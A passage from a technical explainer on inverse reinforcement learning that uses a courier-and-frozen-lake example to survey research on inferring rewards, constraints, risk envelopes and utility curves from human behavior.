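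Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-step proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. This planner fits the courier's detours equally well whether the courier wants parcels delivered, wants them lost or wants nothing. Collecting more data does not help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including all six tests in the table.

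People usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they identify three absurd pairs that are about as short as any compatible pair can be:

- a person who wants nothing and follows the observed policy regardless
- a person who is rewarded just for taking each observed action and takes it for that reason
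- a person who is penalized for taking each observed action and always does the worst possible thing

The three absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, because they can be built from it. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three. By a similar argument, reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds very little length. The explanation that a careful courier wants parcels delivered is therefore hardly simpler than the explanation that the courier wants them lost and reliably fails to lose them. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

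These results depend on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. They also don't show that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for it. A full account would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they pay for wine less. The two also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

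Simplicity doesn't help decide between the realistic explanations of the courier's behavior either, even though they call for opposite advice. "Maximizes the cube root of the payoff" and "maximizes the payoff but usually takes the road out of habit" can each be written as a one-line program, and which program is shorter could depend on the programming language.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls. She might want to win money and be judging her opponent's cards by the odds. Or she might want to lose to him because she hopes to charm him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. Both explanations fit the call, though the goals are opposites. In practice, we could tell them apart by watching what she does when she knows his cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but note that we would already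 be assuming a great deal about how people pursue goals. We could also examine her decision process, since the two explanations involve different calculations, but this works only if we know what each part of the process represents.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*: beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Several kinds of assumption restore an answer, at a price:

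- **Fix how the person decides.** Rawat and Rust describe the standard recipe: assume Boltzmann choice, the true odds and a known weight on later rewards, and treat the reward for one action in each state as known. The remaining rewards then follow from the choice probabilities. For the courier, knowing that the road pays 6 gives the lake value of 4.51 calculated earlier. If the assumed value for the known action is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but may give wrong predictions in new conditions.
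- **Fix the goal.** With a known reward, behavior can reveal beliefs, as in tennis, or limits that the person observes.
- **Fix the beliefs.** Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true odds. This removes the pessimistic courier from the table without any test.
- **Hold the goal constant while conditions change.** Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on proofs that two sufficiently different sets of odds can be enough to identify a reward. Their method chooses the conditions under which to watch an expert and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

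The method of Villin and colleagues also assumes that the expert follows a version of the Boltzmann model with a known β. They show that when this assumption is wrong, the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short under the assumed model. For example, a learner that watched the cube-root courier on both risky and certain ice would find that the ice itself carries no penalty, and would put the whole penalty on lost parcels, at −17.46. If all payoffs then rose tenfold, the learner would expect the courier to cross, but the courier would stay on the road. Changing the odds corrects the invented penalty on ice, but the learner would also need to see choices under different payoffs to find that the penalty on lost parcels is invented.

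### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that risk and uncertainty, which have so far made the observer's task harder, can also make it easier. Suppose officials must decide whether to quarantine a traveler. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, no official would order a quarantine, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about how officials weigh public health against freedom of movement. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently.

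Some repeated decisions have a yes-or-no answer that turns out to be right or wrong, such as an emergency doctor's decision whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Whatever the costs of the four possible outcomes, the best rule depends on only one number, *c*, which is the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined costs of a false alarm and a miss. The rule is to act whenever the probability that action is right is at least *c*. An observer who knows that probability for each case can therefore find *c* by finding the probability at which the person switches from one answer to the other.

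On the lake, crossing when the ice breaks gives up 6, and taking the road when the ice would have held gives up 4. For someone who takes the payoffs at face value, *c* = 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, the same 60% as before. Now suppose the ice's chance of holding varies from morning to morning, the courier and the observer both know it, and the courier crosses only when it is at least 84%. This courier treats a lost parcel as 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, whereas the listed payoffs make it 1.5 times as bad.

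The number of decisions *m* needed to locate the threshold to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where *p_c* measures how often cases near the threshold occur. If the ice's chance of holding is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then *p_c* = 2, and 93 mornings are enough to find the threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If every morning is obvious, with ice that is certain to hold or certain to break, no number of mornings is enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any method will then have at least a 50% chance of missing by more than ε for some value of *c*.

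This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell restrict the planner. They assume that the person minimizes expected loss and that the observer knows the odds. They allow some kinds of imperfection, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of those two. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, Laidlaw and Russell can still recover *c* under an extra condition, but halving the error then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If the observer assumes only that the person comes close to the best possible result, even unlimited data isn't enough to recover *c*. The shortfall limit that Kim and colleagues use is this kind of assumption.

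The threshold also doesn't identify the motive. The cube-root courier switches at 84.3%, the CVaR courier and the courier for whom failure counts as −15 both switch at 84%, and the clumsy courier switches at 86%. Observing 93 mornings would not be enough to distinguish these four. For the first three, this may not matter while the payoffs stay the same, since a machine that crosses at 84% would do what each of them wants. But a machine with good balance working for the clumsy courier should cross at 60%. The method measures the trade-off well, but the tests in the table are still needed to find out what should happen when the payoffs or the carrier change.

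### Inferring a limit

The courier with a 5% cap would switch at 95%. A separate set of methods for such cases, called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, infers the limits a demonstrator respects instead of the rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the learner is given the rewards and looks for behavior that would earn high reward but never appears in the data. Forbidding that behavior makes the demonstrated behavior more probable. The method also favors small sets of constraints, to avoid forbidding everything the demonstrator happened not to do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the list of forbidden states and actions with a learned function, again with the reward given.

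At β = 1, banning the lake raises the predicted share of trips taken by road from 12% to 100%, so ten road trips in a row are over a billion times more likely with the ban than without it. But the courier crosses the lake on 10% of trips, and a single crossing in the log rules out an absolute ban.

A *soft* constraint limits the average instead. Suppose the delivery company tolerates two lost parcels per hundred trips. A courier who otherwise wants the highest average payoff should cross as often as this allows, exactly 10% of trips, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. This explains the whole log, including the mixture of routes, without assuming any error or dislike of risk. It also predicts that if the ice improves and holds on 90% of days, the courier should cross on 20% of trips, whereas the cube-root courier would switch to preferring the lake.

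Ordinary IRL can't represent this courier safely. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some constrained problems, every reward that IRL could infer has an unsafe optimal policy. This happens because the best policy under a limit may have to mix actions. Without the limit, the courier's 90/10 mixture is optimal only if both routes earn the same reward. Crossing on every trip is then also optimal, but it loses 20% of the parcels, ten times the company's limit.

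Most constraint methods assume that the reward is known, because otherwise many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behavior. They can therefore make the opposite mistake to a Boltzmann learner's. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a model of how a system moves and use it to generate behavior near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. They use this behavior as evidence of what the constraint forbids, without having to collect examples of unsafe behavior. In simulated robot control tasks, their method learned constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also used fixed data. But it assumes that the demonstrator would have taken the higher-reward option if allowed. Applied to the cube-root courier, the same reasoning would turn a preference into a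 prohibition and keep the machine off the lake even for a prize of 100. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports more accurate constraints from fewer demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations carefully can therefore help locate a real constraint, but it does not show that the demonstrator was obeying one.

Lindner and colleagues do not have to explain why each person behaved as they did. Their method takes demonstrations from people with different, unknown goals who all respect the same limits. It summarizes each person's behavior by its average on certain features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and treats any mixture of those averages as safe. If one courier never loses a parcel and another loses 2%, a machine may lose anything up to 2%. The method guarantees safety as long as the demonstrations were safe, even if the demonstrators were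 clumsy, mistaken or risk-averse.

The designer still has to choose the features. If the only feature is the share of parcels lost, the machine will use the lake freely once the ice is certain to hold. If the features also include time spent on the ice, the machine may spend no more time there than the most adventurous courier did, even when the risk is gone.

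## Inferring a risk measure from single decisions

A learner can explain the courier's detours without assuming a penalty or a ban if its model of the courier includes an attitude to risk. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) replaced the usual average with an unknown risk measure and inferred the person's measure from demonstrations. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended the method to people who plan several steps ahead.

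### Risk envelopes

Both papers assume that the person uses a *coherent* risk measure, which means one that meets four conditions. The papers state them for costs. For payoffs they become:

- An option that pays at least as much as another in every case scores at least as high.
- Adding a sure amount to every payoff raises the score by that amount.
- Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
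- Two gambles held together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never hurts.

CVaR meets all four conditions, but the cube-root courier breaks the second. Suppose the company adds a flat bonus of 100 to every trip, even when the courier loses the parcel. A courier who uses CVaR at α = 0.4 scores the lake at 105 and the road at 106, and so stays on the road. The cube-root courier values the lake the same as a certain 107.9 and crosses it, because the cube-root curve is almost straight between 100 and 110.

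Every coherent risk measure amounts to a worst-case average. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a theorem that Artzner and colleagues published in 1999 lets us write the score of an uncertain payoff R as

$$\rho(R) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i q_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the payoff in outcome i, q is a list of probabilities for the outcomes, and 𝒫 is a set of such lists called the *risk envelope*. The person behaves as if the least favorable list in the envelope were true. They are risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true probabilities, and consider only the worst outcome if it contains every possible list. For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains every list that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 0.4, a list can give the ice at most a 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 probability of failing, so the lake scores 5, as before.

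An envelope can represent a dislike of known risks or doubt about the odds. Majumdar and colleagues consider this an advantage and illustrate it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when black pays instead. No single guess about the second urn explains both choices, but an envelope that allows any share of red balls from 0 to 1 does, because the second urn's worst-case average payoff is then $0 for either color, compared with $5 for the first.

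However, someone who wants to help the courier needs to know which motive is at work, because a survey of the ice would change the courier's mind only if the motive is doubt.

### Bounds from the courier's choices

On the lake, the ice either holds or fails, so each list in the envelope comes down to one number, the probability of failure. Let q be the highest failure probability in the envelope. The lake's score is then 10 × (1 − q). If we treat each choice as deliberate, two choices are enough to bound q:

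- The courier takes a detour worth 6, so 10 × (1 − q) is at most 6, and q is at least 0.4.
- The courier crosses the lake when the detour pays only 4, so 10 × (1 − q) is at least 4, and q is at most 0.6.

If the courier uses CVaR and knows that the ice fails 20% of the time, then q = 0.2/α, and α must lie between 1/3 and 1/2. A third choice, with the detour worth 5, would halve the range for q. If the courier took the detour, q would lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and α between 1/3 and 0.4.

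We can't infer the lowest failure probability in the envelope from these choices, because it matters only for someone who gains when the ice breaks. Suppose we offer the courier a ticket that pays 10 if the ice fails. The courier who uses CVaR at α = 0.4 scores the ticket at 0, because the envelope includes a failure probability of 0. The pessimist who believes that the ice fails half the time scores it at 5. Both score the crossing at 5, so only their scores for the ticket distinguish them. We can run this test without revealing the true odds to either of them.

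### Learning from graded actions

A choice of amount, such as a driver's or pilot's choice of speed or distance, reveals more than a choice between two routes, which shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. Suppose a driver is following another car, and the ideal gap is 4 car lengths if that car brakes and 1 if it doesn't. The loss is the square of the difference between the actual gap and the ideal one. A driver who cared only about the average loss and thought the other car would brake with probability q would choose a gap of 1 + 3q car lengths.

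If we see the driver keep a gap of 2.2, the method of Majumdar and colleagues first finds the braking probabilities at which no small change in the gap would lower the average cost. The only such probability is 0.4, which gives an average cost of 0.4 × 1.8² + 0.6 × 1.2² = 2.16. The method then discards every probability above 0.4, because each would give the observed gap an average cost higher than 2.16. If the driver's envelope had included 0.45, a slightly longer gap would have had a lower worst-case average cost, and the driver would have chosen it.

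With three or more possible maneuvers, several lists of probabilities can pass the first step, so the method takes the one with the highest average cost. Finding that list is a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. The learner starts with every possible list of probabilities, and each demonstration rules out the ones that don't fit. The remaining set contains the true envelope as long as the demonstrator made no mistakes and the learner has the right costs.

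Singh and colleagues prove that these predictions become exact under strong conditions: the demonstrations contain no errors and eventually cover every situation, and each cost curves upward like the squares above. In their simulation with three possible disturbances, the remaining set was close to the true envelope after about 20 observations.

The procedure is much less reliable when demonstrators make mistakes. Applied to the courier's log, it would remove nothing after a detour, because the road yields 6 regardless of the ice. If the courier never crossed, the learner would therefore keep its starting assumption of the most extreme caution possible. A single crossing when the detour yields 6 would remove every failure probability above 0.4, even if the courier was just not paying attention. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot restore a region it has removed, so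 it also works badly for people whose attitude to risk changes.

### When the costs are unknown too

In most applications, the learner must infer how much the person values each outcome as well as how they weigh the outcomes. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the courier is indifferent between the road and the lake if q = 0.4 and a lost parcel counts as 0, but also if q = 0.2 and a lost parcel counts as −10.

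For single decisions, Singh and colleagues describe the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and speed, and solve for the products of probabilities and weights. This keeps the problem linear, but the products no longer have to come from one list of probabilities and one set of weights, so the bounds become looser. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the weights they recovered still clustered near the true ones.

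Longer plans cause a harder problem. A driver prepares for several things the car ahead might do, but an observer sees only the reaction to what it actually did. Working out all the other planned reactions exactly becomes intractable when each depends on further plans. Singh and colleagues therefore switch to maximum likelihood. They give the driver a limited menu of maneuvers and describe the envelope by a fixed set of flat boundaries that can move inward. The probability of maneuver u is

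$$P(u) \propto \exp(-\beta\, \rho_r(u))$$

where $\rho_r(u)$ is the risk-adjusted cost of the maneuver and r records how far each boundary has moved. The learner adjusts r and the cost weights until the observed maneuvers are as probable as possible. This is the Boltzmann model with a worst-case average in place of the ordinary one. It tolerates occasional slips, but it gives up the guarantee that the estimated envelope contains the true one.

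On the courier's mixed log, at β = 1.47, the earlier learner needed an added penalty for stepping onto the ice to bring the lake's value down to 4.51. The learner with the extra term reaches the same value with q ≈ 0.55, or CVaR at α ≈ 0.36, without changing the payoffs. It fits both the 95% on the roads and the 90% at the lake without modeling the courier as careless.

### The driving game

Singh and colleagues tested this version on ten people in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person followed an "erratic driver" as closely as possible while staying behind and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car did nothing, accelerated, or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four maneuvers but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, they drove for a minute to supply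 training data and another minute for the test.

The comparison model used the same cost features and formula for noisy choice, but averaged over the true probabilities. Both models predicted each 1.5-second stretch of the test. The table shows how much smaller the risk-sensitive model's errors were than the comparison model's, as an average percentage over 51 stretches. It starts with the participant whose distance predictions improved most.

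| Participant | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to lead car | 22.0 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Relative speed | 23.1 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 5.0 | −0.3 |

The risk-sensitive model improved predictions of distance by an average of 10.6%. Participant 4, who stayed about three car lengths behind, looked risk-neutral, and the two models performed about equally well. Predictions improved most for Participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind. At one point when the cars were close, the risk-sensitive model correctly gave braking a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model gave more probability to moves that would have closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model made its worst errors for this driver when the cars were far apart and little was at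 stake.

A risk-neutral learner could in principle have compensated by changing the cost weights. For participant 2, however, the two models learned similar weights, so most of the improvement came from the envelope. This is good evidence that the risk-sensitive model captured something that a different set of costs would have missed.

This result is weaker evidence that the model was missing an attitude to risk. For participant 2, the inferred envelope put the probability of the lead car slowing down at roughly 0.5 to 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. A CVaR envelope contains the true probabilities at every level, so an envelope that excludes them suggests that the driver also misjudged the probabilities. The experiment did not include a risk-neutral model with mistaken beliefs, which would have been the natural alternative to compare. Participant 5's result is even harder to interpret,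 because this driver braked early to keep a safe distance, yet the inferred envelope had a very low probability of the lead car slowing down and a wide range of probabilities of it accelerating.

The original 2017 experiment was less favorable. Majumdar and colleagues had ten people play a simpler game with a joystick, in which the lead car's speed was reset to one of five settings every two seconds. One cautious player dropped back just before each change and then closed in again, which the risk-neutral model failed to predict. The risk-sensitive model predicted the forward distance better for eight of the ten players, by up to about 30%. But for participant 9 its error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. The method had removed almost nothing from this player's envelope, so it predicted extreme caution. Averaged over all ten players, the errors were nearly equal, at 5.85 and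 5.96. The maximum-likelihood version had no comparable failure in its own game, so it looks like the better choice for real people.

### Weighing losses instead of odds

A learner can also leave the probabilities unchanged and adjust its model of how the person values outcomes. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses a curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly than gains. A gain of y has the value k₊y^ζ₊, and a loss of y has the value −k₋y^ζ₋. The ratio of k₋ to k₊ controls how much more losses matter, and the two exponents control how the curve bends on each side of the reference point.

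In their method, the score of a gamble is the amount at which the weighted gains above it balance the weighted losses below it. In the simplest case, gains and losses are weighted linearly, and losses count λ times as much as gains. The lake's score z satisfies 0.8 × (10 − z) = λ × 0.2 × z. At λ = 1, z is the ordinary average of 8. At λ = 3, it is 5.71, so the courier takes the road. Any λ above 2.67 explains the detour. In this simple case, setting λ to 3 lowers the lake's score as much as raising the failure probability from 0.2 to 0.43, so an observer at the lake could not distinguish loss aversion from distorted odds.

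Ratliff and Mazumdar fit the curve by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions more probable. The standard prospect-theory curve can be infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes the calculation unstable, so they smooth it slightly there. They tested the method only on simulated people. In a grid world with known rewards, the learned policies came close to the true ones for agents ranging from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. A second test used real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., to simulate passengers deciding whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price.

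In the most informative test, the agent had a prospect-theory curve, but the learner fitted an exponential one, which cannot bend in opposite directions for gains and losses. The average gap between the true and predicted action probabilities rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the learned policy still reproduced the agent's most likely path. Someone who checked only the path would have accepted the wrong account of the agent's attitude to risk. The experiments also fixed β at 4, so they do not show whether the method can tell a loss-averse person from a careless one.

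Robots that only need to anticipate people can ignore the distinction between deliberate caution and error. Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a prospect-theory model of their human partners. In their user studies, it predicted risky choices better than a model of noisy but risk-neutral choice, and the collaboration became safer and more efficient. They describe taking a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130 as suboptimal. Whether or not that description is fair, a robot can stay out of someone's way by predicting that the person will probably take the $100, but to choose on the person's behalf it must also infer why they would take it.

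### Choosing the questions

Many demonstrations add nothing new. For example, a second detour worth 6 gives the same bound as the first. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the learner controls the lead car and chooses maneuvers likely to expose an unexplored part of the driver's envelope. The costs of an observed action determine the direction of the resulting cut, so the learner can estimate which maneuver will produce a cut unlike the earlier ones, without solving a linear program for every possibility.

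In six simulated problems, with 30 runs of each method per problem, prediction errors fell faster and varied less between runs with the method of Chen and colleagues than with randomly chosen disturbances. For human drivers, they examined only single sessions, because people change their driving style between sessions. The most informative moments tended to follow maneuvers their method would have favored, but they did not compare the two methods directly with these drivers. They also assume the envelope stays fixed, though they acknowledge that people adapt to what they see. A lead car that brakes more often to learn about the driver may make the driver expect more braking.

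A questionnaire avoids this problem if it states the odds of each option. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, designed one with automated financial advice in mind. They start with a finite list of candidate attitudes, each combining a cost function with a weighted mixture of CVaRs, and assume that the true one is on the list. The learner then picks odds for which the leading candidates imply different choices.

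Suppose the courier uses CVaR at either α = 0.35 or α = 0.45. With the usual payoffs, the first candidate crosses if the ice fails less than 14% of the time, and the second if it fails less than 18% of the time. A lake that fails 16% of the time separates them, since the first scores it at 5.43 and the second at 6.44, against 6 for the road. After each answer, the learner reduces a candidate's weight according to its *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's standards:

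$$w_\ell \propto \exp\Big(-k \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{regret}_{\ell,n}\Big)$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the weight of candidate ℓ after N answers, and k sets how quickly the learner updates. If the courier takes the road, the candidate with α = 0.45 has a regret of 0.44. With k = 1, ten such answers reduce its weight to about 1% of the other candidate's.

Cheng and colleagues prove that if there are at least three different costs, then for any two different candidates there is a question that separates them. With only two costs, the learner faces the same problem as with the tennis players. If the courier had to choose between two lakes that both pay 10 or nothing, the courier would choose the safer lake whichever candidate was correct.

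They also prove that randomly chosen questions eventually give the true candidate all the weight, with probability 1. The formula implies that this happens quickly, because each wrong candidate has positive average regret per random question, so its weight relative to the true one shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of answers. The time needed depends on how similar the candidates are. In simulations, the designed questions led to the true attitude much faster than the random ones.

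The proof assumes that every answer is the best one for the person giving it, so someone who always ticks the safe option without reading the question would make the learner increasingly confident in the most cautious candidate on the list.

### New odds and real mistakes

An envelope learned under one set of odds does not determine what to do under another. Suppose the learner has found that the courier treats the ice as having up to a 0.5 probability of failing when the true probability is 0.2. In midwinter, the ice is certain to hold. If the learner keeps the old envelope, it still scores the lake at 5 and stays on the road, just like the learner that wrongly inferred a penalty for stepping onto the ice. If it instead stores the distortion as a ratio, at most 2.5 times the true probability, the failure probability becomes 0 and the learner crosses the lake.

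The ratio is the right choice for a courier who uses CVaR and knows the odds, but not for one who has a fixed, mistaken belief about the ice and has not heard that it has thickened. Singh and colleagues build the true odds into the envelope, which is harmless in their game because the lead car behaves the same way in training and testing. An observer would have to watch a person under several sets of odds to learn which rule the person follows.

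The estimate of caution also depends on how much error the learner assumes. For the courier's 90% preference at the lake, β = 5 gives q ≈ 0.44 and α ≈ 0.45, while β = 0.5 gives q ≈ 0.84 and α ≈ 0.24. A learner that assumes more error (a lower β) has to infer a stronger dislike of risk to explain the same share of detours. Choices between certain payoffs can be used to estimate β separately, because a dislike of risk doesn't affect them.

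This works only if the courier is equally careless everywhere. A courier who takes the usual road out of habit on 89% of trips, and usually crosses the lake on the rest, also detours 90% of the time. If this courier chooses attentively between two ordinary roads, the learner estimates a high β and attributes the detours at the lake to CVaR at α ≈ 0.36. It mistakes error for caution, the opposite of the risk-neutral learner's mistake. A machine that acts on this estimate will keep taking the road, at a loss of 2 per trip to someone who never objected to the gamble.

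## Inferring risk attitudes from sequences of decisions

A courier who makes several trips a day may care more about the day's total than about any single trip. The outcome of the morning trip can then change what the courier chooses in the afternoon, and a learner that analyzes each trip separately will misinterpret that choice.

### How past winnings change a choice

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a choice between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the 50 euros if they have won nothing yet, and to gamble if they already have 1,000 euros.

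A single utility curve can produce both choices. Suppose the gamble pays 150 euros half the time and nothing otherwise, and the person's utility is the square root of their final total. With nothing in hand, the certain 50 euros give a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07, and the gamble gives an expected utility of 0.5 × √150 ≈ 6.12. With 1,000 euros in hand, the safe option gives √1050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble gives 0.5 × √1150 + 0.5 × √1000 ≈ 32.77. The curve is almost straight at these totals, as it is when the company adds a flat bonus to the courier's pay, so the person prefers the gamble for its higher average of 75 euros.

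The cube-root courier's behavior changes in the same way. Suppose the courier makes two trips a day and applies the cube-root curve to the day's total. On the second trip, the lake is better if the courier has already earned 6 or 10, but the road is better if the first parcel was lost, because the courier then has nothing and faces the original choice. The courier should take the lake on the first trip too, because the courier can fall back on the road after a loss. Starting with the lake gives an expected utility of 2.45, compared with 2.38 for starting with the road.

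This courier therefore takes the road only after losing a parcel, which is 10% of all trips. If the courier applied the same utility curve to each trip separately, they would take the road every time. To infer how curved someone's utility is, an observer must first know the period over which that person adds up payoffs.

A policy is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and step, not on how the person got there. Suppose a learner assumes the courier's policy is Markovian and records only which trip of the day it is. The courier crosses on every first trip and on 80% of second trips. Under the Boltzmann model, the learner attributes the other 20% to slips by someone with β = ln(4)/2 ≈ 0.69, although the courier followed an exact rule. Muni, Derman and colleagues find the same problem in programs that copy behavior directly. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using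 Imitation Learning?*, they show that standard imitation methods, which assume that experts maximize the average return and ignore the past, miss some of the policies that are best for a risk-sensitive expert.

### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

The two-trip courier's caution cannot be built into the rewards of ordinary IRL, because no rewards for single trips add up to the cube root of the day's total. The courier values two lost parcels at 0, and one loss plus one successful crossing at ∛10 ≈ 2.15, whichever comes first. Rewards that add up to these values would make two successful crossings worth twice ∛10, or about 4.31, but the courier values them at only ∛20 ≈ 2.71. The mismatch remains even if the first and second trips have different rewards.

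Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. Suppose two reward functions rank every conceivable course of events in the same order by return. If each step of delay shrinks rewards by no more than half, the two returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ must satisfy

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for some constants a and b, with b positive. Changing the units or adding a constant leaves every choice between gambles the same. A risk-averse utility curve has to keep the order of certain outcomes while changing the choices between gambles, so no step-by-step reward can reproduce it. This rules out all the standard curves, including powers, logarithms, exponentials and quadratics. The condition on delay is mild, since designers usually shrink rewards by 10% per step or less, and it may not even be necessary.

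The result concerns the ranking of all policies. A single cautious policy is easy to fit, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is the best one under some ordinary reward. For example, a reward of 1 for each road trip and 0 for each crossing fits a courier who never crosses. Like the invented penalty on ice, this reward causes problems when conditions change. Skalse and Abate add that training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

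The problem can be partly solved if only one history leads to each state. The designer could split the second trip into separate states for a courier who has earned 0, 6 or 10, then choose the rewards in each state to match the curve. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the rewards would be wrong as soon as the road's pay changed. It is better to keep the payoffs as they are and learn the curve separately.

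### Learning the utility curve

In the model of Lazzati and Metelli, the demonstrator follows a policy that maximizes the expected utility of the total reward over H steps:

$$\pi^E \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $r_h(s_h, a_h)$ is the reward at step h, and U is a continuous, increasing function. If U is linear, the demonstrator is risk-neutral, as is usually assumed. The learner knows the rewards and has to find U, a task called *utility learning*. Learning the rewards and U together is harder and is left to future work.

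To find the best policy for a given curve, they enlarge the state to include the reward accumulated so far. For the courier, "second trip" becomes "second trip with 0 earned", "second trip with 6 earned" and so on. In the enlarged problem, the only reward comes at the end and equals U of the total, so ordinary planning methods can solve it. They also construct a four-step problem in which the best Markovian policy, which ignores past rewards, falls 0.5 short of the optimum on a utility scale from 0 to 4.

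The number of possible reward totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten states and two actions, there could be up to 20⁴ = 160,000 different totals before the fifth step. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a grid. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the grid spacing is 0.05, only 81 totals remain.

When every outcome is certain, the shape of the curve doesn't affect behavior, because every increasing curve ranks the totals in the same order. The courier's choices between ordinary roads therefore provide no evidence about U.

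Even risky choices are usually consistent with many utility curves. If we scale the courier's curve so that U(0) = 0 and U(10) = 10, crossing the lake has an expected utility of 8. A courier who always takes the road therefore reveals only that U(6) is at least 8. The cube root gives 8.43, but 9.5 would fit equally well. If the ice improves and holds 90% of the time, crossing has an expected utility of 9, so a courier with U(6) = 8.43 would cross and one with U(6) = 9.5 would not. If the road's pay drops to 5 instead, the old choices show only that U(5) is less than U(6).

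Lazzati and Metelli prove that both kinds of change can leave two compatible curves with entirely different optimal policies. Imitation is unsafe even in the original environment, because a policy that is almost optimal under one compatible curve can be a full unit of utility worse than the best policy under another.

Watching the same person in several environments narrows the range of curves that fit their behavior. The cube-root courier's switching point of 84.3% fixes U(6) at 8.43. Repeating this with roads that pay 1, 2, 3 and so on would trace the rest of the curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that observations covering all possible odds and rewards identify the curve uniquely. No one could collect that much data, but each new environment can rule out curves that the earlier ones allowed.

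### Two algorithms and a small study

The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a proposed curve. For each environment, it estimates the expected utility the demonstrator achieved under that curve, then computes the best achievable expected utility by planning in the enlarged state. The difference is the curve's shortfall. The algorithm accepts the curve if the shortfalls from all environments add up to less than a chosen limit.

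Consider the original log again, with one trip per episode and detours on 90% of them. On the same scale from 0 to 10, three familiar curves give the following results:

| Curve | Value of road | Value of lake | Courier's average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.00 | 8 | 6.20 | 1.80 |
| Square root | 7.75 | 8 | 7.77 | 0.23 |
| Cube root | 8.43 | 8 | 8.39 | 0.04 |

A limit of 0.1 would accept the cube root and reject the other two.

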